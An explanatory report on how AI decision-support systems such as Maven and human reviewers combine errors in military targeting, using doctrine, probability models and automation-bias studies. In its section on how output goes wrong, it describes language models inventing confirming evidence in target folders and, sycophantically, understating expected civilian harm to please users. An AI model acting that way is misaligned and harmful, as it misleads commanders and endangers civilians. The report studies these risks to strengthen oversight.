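# How AI and human errors combine in military targeting

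## How does a machine recommendation become an approved target?

In military targeting, armed forces choose what to attack, rank the targets by priority, and match a weapon or other response to each one. Most of this happens at desks, where analysts study satellite photographs and intercepted communications, write up a file on a place or person, and pass it to colleagues who check it before a commander orders anything. Since 2017 the United States has been adding artificial intelligence to this work, and Israel and Ukraine have used similar software in their own wars.

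The software is usually an *AI decision-support system*, a program that finds, ranks or describes possible targets and leaves the decision to a person. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons does not cover such systems. They attribute this to a presumption that human judgment stays intact so long as a human gives the order. They think the presumption is wrong, because the system has already narrowed the options by the time a person looks at them. How far this is true depends on what each person in the chain sees, and on whether any of it comes from a source other than the machine's own inputs.

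*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's public doctrine, divides the American targeting process into six phases, which can overlap: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of weapons and other capabilities, the commander's decision, the mission, and assessment of the results. US forces must follow this doctrine unless a commander judges that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. The doctrine also predates the use of language models in targeting, so practice in a given war may differ.

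### From a database record to an attack

Suppose an enemy army runs a walled vehicle depot at the edge of a provincial town. The steps in this example come from military doctrine. US regional commands keep databases of possible targets for their contingency plans. Well before any fighting, an analyst enters the depot in one of these databases with an identification number, coordinates and a description of what it does.

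The next step is a *nomination*, a proposal that the force attack the depot. *Targeteers*, the specialists who build and check the files, open an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages holding images, coordinates, an account of the depot's value to the enemy and notes on legal and civilian concerns. If the targeteers lack information, intelligence analysts request more, including new photographs. They do this when an entry is missing, so an entry filled in eight years ago does not prompt a request, even if it is out of date.

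*Vetting* means checking that the intelligence behind a nomination is accurate, above all that the place is used as its folder describes. In US doctrine, vetting is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation, or that may have both military and civilian uses. They advise against vetting every target, because that would strain the intelligence agencies and take effort away from the risky cases. When a commander asks for vetting, the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate leads a group that includes the Defense Intelligence Agency, the CIA, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery. The group describes the risk and uncertainty to the commander, who keeps full authority to attack.

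Making vetting optional is a sensible way to ration scarce analysts, but a commander has to suspect that a site is doubtful before sending it to the people who could check. If the army moved out of the depot and nobody in the command noticed, the file looks like that of any other depot. The doctrine elsewhere says that validation, the next step, applies to "vetted" targets, which is hard to reconcile with optional vetting. Presumably an unvetted depot goes forward on the command's own quality control. Under a further rule, which appears in Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*, a folder can't be vetted if it lacks minimal notes on collateral damage and on the intelligence that an attack would gain or lose. This rule checks that the folder is complete, not that its contents are correct.

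In *validation*, a target validation board or similar body decides whether attacking the depot would comply with the law, the commander's orders and the rules of engagement. Under the law of war, an object that is normally civilian becomes a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage, in both cases "under the circumstances ruling at that time". The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a school or shop occupied by enemy troops, which is a military objective while they are there and may stop being one when they leave. Whether a target is lawful therefore depends on current facts, but a board that works from the folder relies on evidence that may be out of date. A military lawyer must be immediately available throughout and "should be consulted" at every level of command,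 which is slightly short of requiring a lawyer's signature on each target.

Alongside their target lists, militaries keep a *no-strike list* of protected places such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and embassies. The list protects only the places that someone has entered on it. If a listed clinic stands next to the depot, planners must take steps to limit harm to the clinic. If the enemy is using the clinic as a firing position, the commander must ask for it to be removed from the list before anyone can lawfully authorise a strike on it.

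Once validated, the depot goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if some limit applies, such as a ban on cluster munitions. An air, land or naval component of the force can then nominate it again, this time for attack within a particular period. Specialists called weaponeers work out which munition would be suitable, and trained and certified staff estimate the likely harm to civilians and their property. The doctrine requires this estimate for every target that has a proposed weapon. The estimate covers what lies around the target and largely assumes that the target itself has been correctly identified. If the file describes a building as a barracks, the people inside do not count as civilians. An error in the file can therefore make the estimate too low, and a low estimate keeps the decision at a lower level, since only cases above a set threshold go to the Secretary of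 Defense or the President.

The commander then approves, rejects or amends a prioritised list. The commander normally sees less of the evidence than the targeteers did, because targeteers condense each folder into a brief, planners build a plan from the briefs, and the commander hears a summary of the plan. However, the Joint Chiefs of Staff say that the intelligence agencies should get another chance to raise concerns at this stage, especially if a long time has passed since validation.

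The people who plan and carry out the mission make the last check. They are supposed to ask whether the target still matters and whether its location is accurate. They also need *positive identification*, which rests on observing the target's characteristics by eye or through sensors. For a planned target, these steps "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions". If the intelligence turns out to be faulty and the depot is no longer a lawful target, they must cancel or suspend the attack. But it is much easier to confirm that a fixed building is the one in the folder than to find out who uses it now, and a missile crew far from the target may have no view of it at all.

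### Why a record can outlive the facts

In 2018 the central store for all this was the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, which held intelligence on installations, military forces, equipment and population centres around the world. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), an instruction since replaced, explains who could change it. In some parts, any organisation with the right permissions could build and own records. In the controlled part, only a "responsible producer", an organisation with assigned authority over that kind of record, could create, update or delete an entry. Other organisations with access had to submit a change request for review.

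The rule protects the database from careless edits, but it also means that an analyst in another office who spots children's playground equipment in the depot's yard cannot correct the entry directly. The defence intelligence system also divides subjects among offices to minimise duplicated effort, which makes it less likely that a second office is looking at the depot at all. To notice a change on the ground, somebody has to look again at a site that, according to the record, needs no attention.

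MIDB continuously copied its contents, including outdated entries, among hundreds of nodes. A web service assembled each target folder from databases whenever a user asked for it, so a targeteer, a lawyer and a mission planner could each open a brand-new copy and find the same outdated sentence. The database also held both the target lists and the no-strike lists. An analyst who never learns that a clinic has moved into a depot will leave the depot on the target list and won't add the clinic to the no-strike list.

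The military already knew all this. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) highlights a bolded warning in the 2016 instruction that poor diligence in developing targets can, in extreme cases, cause strategic damage to the United States and its allies. Press accounts of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, including one by Military Times, also mention outdated intelligence of roughly this kind.

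### Targets that appear during operations

The depot is a case of *deliberate targeting*, which covers targets that planners know about in advance. *Dynamic targeting* covers targets that emerge during operations, usually within the current 24 hours, such as a missile launcher that pulls out of a tunnel or a known site that suddenly becomes worth attacking. The doctrine gives it six steps of its own: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means establishing the target's location and identity. Validation and the estimate of civilian harm are still required, but both happen in the "target" step, along with the choice of weapon and the approval.

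The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standard of diligence for planned and dynamic targets, but allow a dynamic target to go forward with a less detailed file. A dynamic target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. An aircraft that carries both a camera and a weapon may carry out every step from finding a target to attacking it by itself, with much less coordination than usual. For the most urgent targets, such as a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction towards the force, the commander can decide in advance to accept a higher risk, including to civilians.

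Reviewers generally have plenty of time to check planned targets, though the evidence is sometimes old. For targets of opportunity, they have fresh video but hardly any time. Software that produces long lists of fixed sites in minutes could leave reviewers with old evidence and little time to check it.

### What the software does at each step

The main American platform is the *Maven Smart System*, built by the data analytics company Palantir. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, an effort to sort through drone footage with computer vision. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven replaces "eight or nine systems" with a single display. According to Stanley, a commander can go from identifying a target to selecting the force that will strike it by clicking on a screen. He was speaking at Palantir's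 own conference, so his account is best read as a description of what the product does when it works.

In late 2024, Maven added Anthropic's language model, Claude. Anthropic has since lost that role, after refusing to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the military has recruited other companies, including OpenAI. The table lists what such software may do as the depot goes from recommendation to approved target. The last column shows which functions come from reports about Maven and which come from an illustrative scenario in the memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways.

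| Step | What the software may do | Who describes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building the record | Detect objects in drone and satellite images; combine images with radar and intercepted signals | Klare, on Maven |
| Nomination | List targets by type and rank them by importance | Klare, on Maven |
| Legal review | Draft a legal justification for each strike | Military Times, on Maven |
| Choice of weapon | Propose a unit, a munition and a line of attack | Klare, on Maven |
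| Estimate of civilian harm | Calculate the expected harm, and recalculate it if the munition changes | Rosen and Anderson-Samways, as an illustration |
| Commander's approval | Present options with their risks | Rosen and Anderson-Samways, as an illustration |
| After the attack | Review damage reports and produce new target lists | Klare, on Maven |

The table does not include vetting or the last check before launch, though a model could summarise the evidence for a vetter, and image software could compare a live picture with the one in the folder. Using AI for legal drafting changes the lawyer's job, because the lawyer starts with a finished argument for a strike instead of having to build one from the facts.

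The software also reduces the number of people who handle the evidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and twenty people, performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than two thousand. Presumably some of those two thousand were doing work that a machine does better, and some were in a position to notice that something looked odd.

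### How the output goes wrong

The simplest machine error is a *false detection*. For example, image software may label a row of parked buses as military trucks, which makes a town's bus station look like a military site. A reviewer who looks at the picture has a fair chance of catching this error if the picture is clear. The software can also miss real trucks under camouflage.

*Wrong association* is harder to see. Each piece of evidence is sound, but the software links the pieces incorrectly. For example, it might link a genuine intercepted call from an enemy officer to a genuine photograph of a depot, when the officer was calling from the house across the road. Checking the call and the photograph separately would not reveal the mistake, and a display that fuses them may show the link only as a single dot on a map.

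With *outdated input*, the software works as designed but uses a record that is no longer true. Better algorithms help little unless somebody gives them newer evidence. An enemy can also supply false input on purpose, for instance by spoofing sensor data.

Ranking tends to make these errors worse. Targets are scored for importance on the assumption that they have been identified correctly, so if the software mistakes a bus station for an army headquarters, the bus station moves up the list.

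Language models add *invented or overconfident text*. A model drafting the depot's description might include a claim that recent imagery confirms continued military use when no such imagery exists, and the false sentence would look like the others in the folder. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also worry about sycophancy, the tendency to give users the answers they want, which could mean understating the expected civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. Researchers have observed such failures in experiments with advanced models, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider it plausible, not established, that the same failures would affect targeting.

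AI systems other than language models can also be overconfident. Major General Daniel Simpson said in 2021 that an experimental US Air Force targeting program was about 25 per cent accurate in real conditions but rated its own confidence at 90 per cent, Military Times reports. "It was confidently wrong," he said, blaming the training data the Air Force had supplied. A program calculates its confidence score from the data it has, so the score cannot account for a change missing from that data, such as a depot's closure last year.

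### How people go wrong

Analysts made targeting errors long before this software existed, and the errors come in two basic kinds. An analyst can misread evidence, for example by mistaking a school's perimeter wall for a military one, or fail to seek it, for example by approving a depot as a target without asking for a photograph from the past year. A later reviewer can spot a misreading because the image is in the file, but the file has no record of a photograph that nobody requested.

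Working with a machine adds further ways to fail. One is what psychologists call *automation bias*, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. For example, a reviewer shows automation bias by examining a human colleague's nominations line by line but approving the software's with little scrutiny, when both are wrong equally often. Accepting a recommendation that later proves wrong is not by itself a sign of bias, since even a very reliable system will sometimes be wrong and a reasonable person will sometimes accept its errors.

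According to Kahn and colleagues, the bias usually takes two forms. In a *commission error*, a person acts on the machine's wrong advice. For example, the software labels the bus station a depot, and the reviewer approves the strike although buses are visible in the photograph. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert. For example, the software shows no protected sites near the depot, so the reviewer doesn't search for any and misses the clinic next door. In 2018, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave a similar warning against "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise".

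*Algorithm aversion*, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good enough to use. For example, software might correctly flag that the vehicles in a yard are now school buses, and an experienced targeteer might dismiss the flag because the previous version raised so many false alarms. Training people to distrust the machine can therefore also lead to civilian deaths. Kahn and colleagues note that someone with a strong automation bias cannot also be averse, but someone without the bias is not necessarily averse and may simply rely on the system as much as its accuracy justifies.

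A careful targeteer can still approve a wrong target when the official database is out of date. Suppose an army left a depot years ago, but the database still lists it as active and the software nominates it. A targeteer who doesn't trust the software checks the database and finds that it supports the nomination.

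## When does a second check fail to reduce errors?

The careful targeteer's lookup fails as a second check because it relies on the same database as the software. Many checks share only some sources of error with the step they review, and simple probability shows how much these checks reduce errors. The error rates in the worked examples below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

A wrong target reaches the approved list when a person or a machine nominates it and the reviewers then miss the mistake:

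P(wrong target approved) = P(wrong nomination) × P(reviewers miss it, given that it is wrong)

If 50 out of 1,000 nominations are wrong and reviewers miss 20 per cent of those, 10 wrong targets get through. If new software produces 3,000 nominations in the same time and both error rates stay the same, 30 wrong targets get through.

A reviewer who approves all of these nominations unread makes the right call on 95 per cent of them but misses every wrong one. The second factor is conditional on the nomination being wrong, so an army has to estimate it from what reviewers do with nominations that it knows to be wrong.

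### Two checks that share some mistakes

Suppose a program screens nominations for signs of error and misses a fraction m of the wrong ones. A human reviewer then looks at the same nominations and misses a fraction h. The share of wrong nominations that both of them miss is:

P(both miss) = mh + r√(m(1−m)h(1−h))

The first term, mh, is the share of wrong nominations that both the program and the reviewer miss if their misses are independent. The second term adjusts for any correlation, r, between their misses. Suppose the program misses 10 per cent of wrong nominations (m = 0.1) and the reviewer misses 20 per cent (h = 0.2). The first term is then 0.02 and the square root is 0.12. If r = 0, 2 per cent of wrong nominations get past both checks. If r = 0.5, 8 per cent do, four times as many, even though the individual miss rates are unchanged.

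At r = 0.5, the reviewer misses 80 per cent of the errors that the program missed (0.08 divided by 0.1), but only 20 per cent of all errors. An army that tests its reviewers on a random sample of errors will get the 20 per cent figure, which underestimates how often they miss the errors that the program missed.

With these miss rates, r can't rise above about 0.67, because the two checks can't jointly miss more than the program misses alone. At that maximum, the reviewer catches nothing that the program missed. The correlation can also be negative. O'Reilly's *Risk Assessment*, an engineering textbook, distinguishes positive dependence, where one component's failure makes another's more likely, from negative dependence, where it makes the other's less likely. A program that confuses buses with trucks and a reviewer who grew up in the town might have negatively correlated misses, and they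 would then jointly miss less than the formula gives at r = 0.

Shared evidence is the most obvious source of positive correlation between reviewers' mistakes, and shared training is another. But reviewers can make the same mistakes even if they never talk and work from separate evidence, because some cases are hard for everybody. Suppose half of the errors are easy to catch and each reviewer misses 5 per cent of them, while the other half are hard to catch and each reviewer misses 35 per cent. Each reviewer then misses 20 per cent on average. If their mistakes are unrelated within each half, two reviewers both miss about 6 per cent of all errors, compared with the 4 per cent found by multiplying their average miss rates.

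Correlation also changes what a commander should conclude from two approvals. The earlier example had 1,000 nominations, 50 of them wrong. Assuming for simplicity that every sound nomination passes both checks, about 1 in 950 doubly approved targets is wrong if the checks are independent, and about 1 in 240 if r = 0.5. People do seem to mistake correlated checks for independent ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a radiology study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions failed to improve average performance. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its reading as independent of their own.

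### One fault that defeats every reviewer

Adding reviewers looks very effective if their mistakes are unrelated. Fifty of the same 1,000 nominations are wrong, and three reviewers each miss 20 per cent of the wrong ones. A target goes ahead only if all three approve it. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same error 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of the time, so they approve 0.4 wrong targets on average.

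Now suppose that 25 of the 50 errors come from one outdated record, such as an old survey of a garrison whose buildings now belong to civilians. All three reviewers rely on the survey, and 90 per cent of the time they all miss the error, so 22.5 wrong targets get through. The other 25 errors are unrelated and add another 0.2, for a total of about 22.7, more than fifty times as many as before.

The table shows what happens to this total under different changes. All of the figures are again illustrations.

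| Arrangement | Wrong targets that survive, on average |
| --- | --- |
| Three reviewers, all 50 errors unrelated | 0.4 |
| Three reviewers, 25 errors from the outdated survey | 22.7 |
| The same, plus a fourth reviewer who reads the same survey | 22.5 |
| The same three, each missing only 10 per cent of the unrelated errors | 22.5 |
| The same three, after an update removes 20 of the 25 survey errors | 4.7 |
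| The same three, plus a fourth who uses new photographs and misses 20 per cent of all errors | 4.5 |

The fourth reviewer is no more skilled in the last row than in the third row, but has different evidence. For this arithmetic, an *independent check* is a review whose evidence and likely mistakes differ from those of the step it reviews. A review by someone in another building who opens the same target folder is not independent, even if that person reports to a different commander.

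Reliability engineers have worked on the same problem for decades. A nuclear plant may have several pumps so that cooling continues if one breaks, but a flood can stop them all. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define a *common-cause failure* as an event in which several failures share one cause, and warn that such events can undo the benefit of redundancy. They date the first guideline on modelling them to a 1975 US reactor safety study. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, still describe these failures as important contributors to risk in commercial nuclear plants. In targeting, the equivalent is a *common-cause error*, one fault that defeats several checks at once. From press accounts, the strike on the school in Minab seems to be a real example.

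Engineers' simplest tool for this is the beta-factor model. It splits a component's failures into those that happen individually and those that come from a shared cause. Under the assumption in PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software manual, every component in the group fails when the shared cause occurs. The number β is the fraction of each component's failures that are of the shared kind. For n reviewers who each miss a fraction q of the errors, the joint miss rate is roughly:

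P(all miss) ≈ βq + ((1−β)q)ⁿ

With q = 0.2, β = 0.1 and three reviewers, this comes to about 2.6 per cent, so about 1.3 of the 50 wrong targets survive. That is three times the figure for independent reviewers, although nine-tenths of each reviewer's misses are independent of the others'. Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term, so the total can't fall below βq, here one wrong target in every 50.

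The model is crude because a shared cause may make two reviewers err but not the third. Estimating β is also hard, and presumably harder for analysts than for pumps, because an error that everyone missed may never come to light. A framework report for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests a way around this by defining common-cause failures as dependent failures whose causes the risk model does not explicitly include. A planner who lists "the survey is out of date" as a separate event therefore removes it from β, and can ask how likely it is and what would reveal it.

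### Sensitivity and suspicion

So far each reviewer has had a single miss rate. But reviewers can miss fewer errors just by objecting more often, though they will then also object to more correct decisions. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out signals from noise, separates reviewers' skill from their willingness to object. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, point out that the theory applies equally to a person, a machine or the two together.

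A reviewer can be modeled as scoring each nomination by how suspicious it looks. Wrong nominations score higher on average than sound ones, but the two groups' scores overlap. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the scores. The *decision threshold* is the score above which the reviewer objects.

For example, a reviewer with d′ = 1.68 and a threshold halfway between the averages misses 20 per cent of wrong nominations and objects to 20 per cent of sound ones. Among the 1,000 nominations, the reviewer makes 40 justified objections and 190 unjustified ones. If a commander tells the reviewer to be more suspicious, the threshold drops. Cutting misses to 5 per cent this way raises the number of unjustified objections to about 460, nearly half of all sound nominations. Reducing misses without adding unjustified objections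 requires greater sensitivity, which comes from better evidence or more skill.

Even the less suspicious reviewer's objections are mostly wrong, because wrong nominations are rare. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) likewise note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that often only a small proportion of automated warnings are true, even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict.

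The example with three reviewers left out the sound targets they would stop. If each reviewer independently objects to 20 per cent of sound nominations, and any one objection stops a target, they hold up about 49 per cent of the sound ones. If it takes two objections to stop a target, they hold up only about 10 per cent, but 5.2 wrong targets get through instead of 0.4. In an experiment reported in *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*, each member of a group saw a noisy display and voted on whether it contained a signal. Groups of five or seven did best with a simple majority and worse with stricter rules. A military that cares much more about avoiding civilian deaths than about missing a depot still has a reason to let any one reviewer veto a target, but its staff will be under pressure to object less.

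The most influential application of this theory to people working with machines is Sorkin and Woods (1985), *Systems with Human Monitors*. They considered automated factories, airliner cockpits and power plant control rooms, where an automated detector alerts an operator, who looks at the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. They modelled the detector and operator as observers of noisy, partly correlated channels. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the detector the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is generally not the best for the detector and operator together, because their combined performance depends heavily on the operator's workload and response to alarms.

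Suppose the detector is a program that flags doubtful nominations with the same sensitivity as the reviewer above. At the halfway threshold, it flags 230 of the 1,000 nominations, which gives a reviewer on an eight-hour shift about two minutes for each. At a higher threshold, it might flag 30 of the wrong nominations and 73 of the sound ones, which leaves more than four minutes for each. Testing the program alone would not show whether the higher threshold is better, because that also depends on what a reviewer can find out in the extra time and on whether anyone looks at the 20 wrong nominations left unflagged.

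The theory also puts a ceiling on what a second observer can add. Suppose two observers have the same sensitivity, and the noise in their scores has correlation r. (This r describes the evidence, so it isn't the same number as the correlation between misses.) The best they can do is average their scores. Averaging leaves the distance between wrong and sound nominations at d′, but reduces the variance from 1 to (1+r)/2. Dividing the distance by the new standard deviation gives:

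Combined sensitivity = d′√(2/(1+r))

At r = 0, this is a gain of 41 per cent, and at r = 0.8 it is 5 per cent. The reviewer with d′ = 1.68 misses 20 per cent of wrong nominations. Adding an equally good partner with unrelated evidence would cut the misses to about 6 per cent without increasing unjustified objections, but one whose evidence correlates at 0.8 would cut them only to about 18 per cent. Sorkin and Dai (1994), in *Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*, worked out the best achievable performance for groups of any size. With many equally good observers, the gain approaches a factor of √(1/r), so at r = 0.8 even a large group of analysts could improve on one of them by at most 12 per cent.

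In practice, people usually fall short of these ceilings. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tested a theory that operators move their threshold in the direction of an automated aid's verdict, but by less than they should. Reviewers also rarely average scores. They see a recommendation and say yes or no, which loses the information about how confident each side was.

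### Experiments that pair people with AI

The largest body of evidence on how human-AI pairs perform comes from civilian tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that results from different tasks can be compared.

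On average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.23). That loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) in tasks where people chose among fixed options, which is roughly what a target reviewer does. Pairs beat both partners when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

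One experiment in the collection shows the difference well because it used the same design for several tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. When it was classifying birds, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. The hotel review results fit this explanation. If the AI's and people's errors were independent, at least one of the two was right 88 per cent of the time, so the pair often chose the wrong answer when one of them had the right one.

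The experiments differ greatly, and much of the variation remains unexplained. They also measure average accuracy, while the case for human review in targeting rests largely on preventing rare, terrible mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues say that including people may be worthwhile for that reason, even where the AI is more accurate on average.

The systems in these experiments are now old, and results were already changing by 2022–23. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from those years alone showed no overall effect in either direction. But the gap remains with newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier collection. Human–AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results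 included the AI alone. Similarly, in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently beat the model alone in the studies that allowed the comparison.

Pairs in the 2026 collection did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. That fits the arithmetic of independent checks, but it is a correlation across studies that also differ in other ways. The researchers faced a similar problem when auditing their agents' work. They used a second agent from a different model family, but caution that models from different families may still make similar errors. Their own checks covered only 30 papers at each stage.

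Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the machine. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind that result included conditions in which participants found out the right answer after each case. Human–AI pairs tended to do better with this feedback, though the evidence for a difference was weak. The evidence was stronger for AI that explained its advice, which was associated with a clear loss without feedback (g = −0.31) and a likely gain with it (g = 0.3, with a wide margin of error). No experiment deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

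If Berger and colleagues are right, targeting is a bad environment for learning. A target reviewer may wait months to learn that a building was a clinic, or never learn it, whereas a radiologist may get a biopsy result within weeks. Without timely feedback, software that explains its nominations fluently would resemble the condition in which pairs did worst.

### Reviewers who know about each other

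The formulas above take a reviewer's miss rate as fixed. But people may work less carefully because they know that someone else will check, or that the software already has, and this can cancel the benefit of another check even when the evidence is independent.

Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 20 per cent of wrong nominations. The army adds a second reviewer, and both relax until each misses 45 per cent. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20 per cent, which is no better than the single reviewer did. If their misses are positively correlated, they do worse. The formulas can't predict whether trained reviewers would relax that much, because that depends on factors such as workload and how reliable the software has seemed.

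## Why do trained reviewers accept a wrong recommendation?

Psychologists and radiologists have run experiments on how carefully people check a machine's work, covering three behaviours that can let a wrong target through. A reviewer may accept wrong advice (a commission error), assume nothing is wrong because the machine gave no warning (an omission error), or dismiss a correct warning, such as a pop-up showing that the newest photograph of a depot is eight years old.

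A reviewer who dismisses a correct warning relies on the machine too little, so this error is not automation bias. All three errors end with an approved target, so the outcome alone doesn't show which one occurred.

### Looking less once a machine has answered

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment from her work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier. Eighty undergraduates did a simplified version of a pilot's job on a computer. They steered with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told this half that the aid could make mistakes but that the other instruments were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

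On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, though the gauges or the map on the same screen contradicted them. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

The aid still improved the students' average score, from 83.7 correct responses out of 100 to 88.7. On the 88 events where the aid was right, students who had it got 83.0 right and the others got 71.9. Subtracting these from the totals shows that on the 12 events where students needed to catch the aid's mistakes, those who had it got about 6 right and the others got nearly 12.

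These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. A targeteer may therefore sincerely say that the software often gets things wrong and still follow it.

Mosier and Skitka, whom Kahn and colleagues quote, explain that people use automation as a shortcut, a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". People could either fail to look at the other evidence or look at it and give it too little weight. For example, one reviewer might never open the new photograph of the depot, while another might open it, see a set of swings, and assume that the software's recommendation rests on better evidence.

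Recent studies of breast imaging suggest that both happen. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a July 2026 study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten professional mammogram readers examined 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. Fourteen of the cases were cancers that the tool failed to mark. The median reader detected 71 per cent of these without the tool and 39 per cent with it.

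Eye-tracking cameras showed that the readers looked slightly less at these cases when they had the tool. Their gaze settled on 0.44 places per second instead of 0.47, for 0.54 seconds each time instead of 0.56. Such small changes probably don't explain the whole fall in detection, so some readers probably looked at the tumour and dismissed it. The study was a small pilot, and the readers always did the unaided reading first, so something other than the tool may have changed in the six weeks between readings.

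*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) shows more clearly how reviewers can give evidence too little weight. Trainee radiologists classified breast images and recommended what to do about each patient, and some of them saw a wrong risk estimate from an AI. Those trainees changed their recommendation to follow the estimate in 19.4 per cent of the cases they had classified correctly. A targeteer who did the same would write "possible school" in the notes but still approve the strike the AI recommended.

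### Attention moves to other work

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey emphasise attention. They use *complacency* to mean poor monitoring of a machine, and find that it occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Skitka's students were in this position because the steering needed constant corrections while the aid seemed to be handling the gauges. A targeteer who has a phone ringing and a briefing to write while reviewing a recommendation is in the same position.

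People unintentionally shift attention away from whatever works well, which is reasonable up to a point. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

Busier people don't always make more of these errors, which suggests that attention isn't the whole explanation. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell and colleagues tested people using software that warns about unsafe prescriptions. Participants missed prescribing errors that the software hadn't flagged and acted on alerts that were wrong. To the researchers' surprise, more complex tasks and interruptions made no difference to either kind of error. Interruptions end, while a continuous second task does not, which may explain why studies using such a task got different results.

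### Why a better machine can get less scrutiny

If people watch a machine less closely the longer it works well, they should be most likely to miss a mistake when the machine is very reliable. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Presumably people kept checking the second aid because its accuracy varied.

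Kahn and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The comparison can't quite show that, because an aid that alternates between good and bad periods is both less accurate on average and less predictable, and either difference could explain why people stay alert.

A more accurate machine also makes fewer mistakes for reviewers to miss, so the number of wrong targets they approve can rise or fall. In the earlier example, reviewers let through 10 of 50 wrong nominations. Suppose an upgrade cuts the wrong nominations to 20. If reviewers relax until they miss half, 10 still get through. The upgrade reduces that number only if they miss fewer than half. These figures are invented, but an army could measure the real ones by retesting its reviewers after each upgrade.

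### Missing errors because they are rare

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, even without a machine's advice. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), people searching images for an object missed it 7 per cent of the time when half of the images contained it, and 30 per cent of the time when 1 per cent did. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

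A target reviewer is looking for wrong nominations, which are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that when the thing people are looking for is rare, their sensitivity stays much the same but their decision threshold rises. According to a leading theory, people also have a separate threshold for giving up the search. Studies of baggage screening fit this theory. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people looking for rare threats examine fewer objects in each bag and are quicker to answer that there is nothing there.

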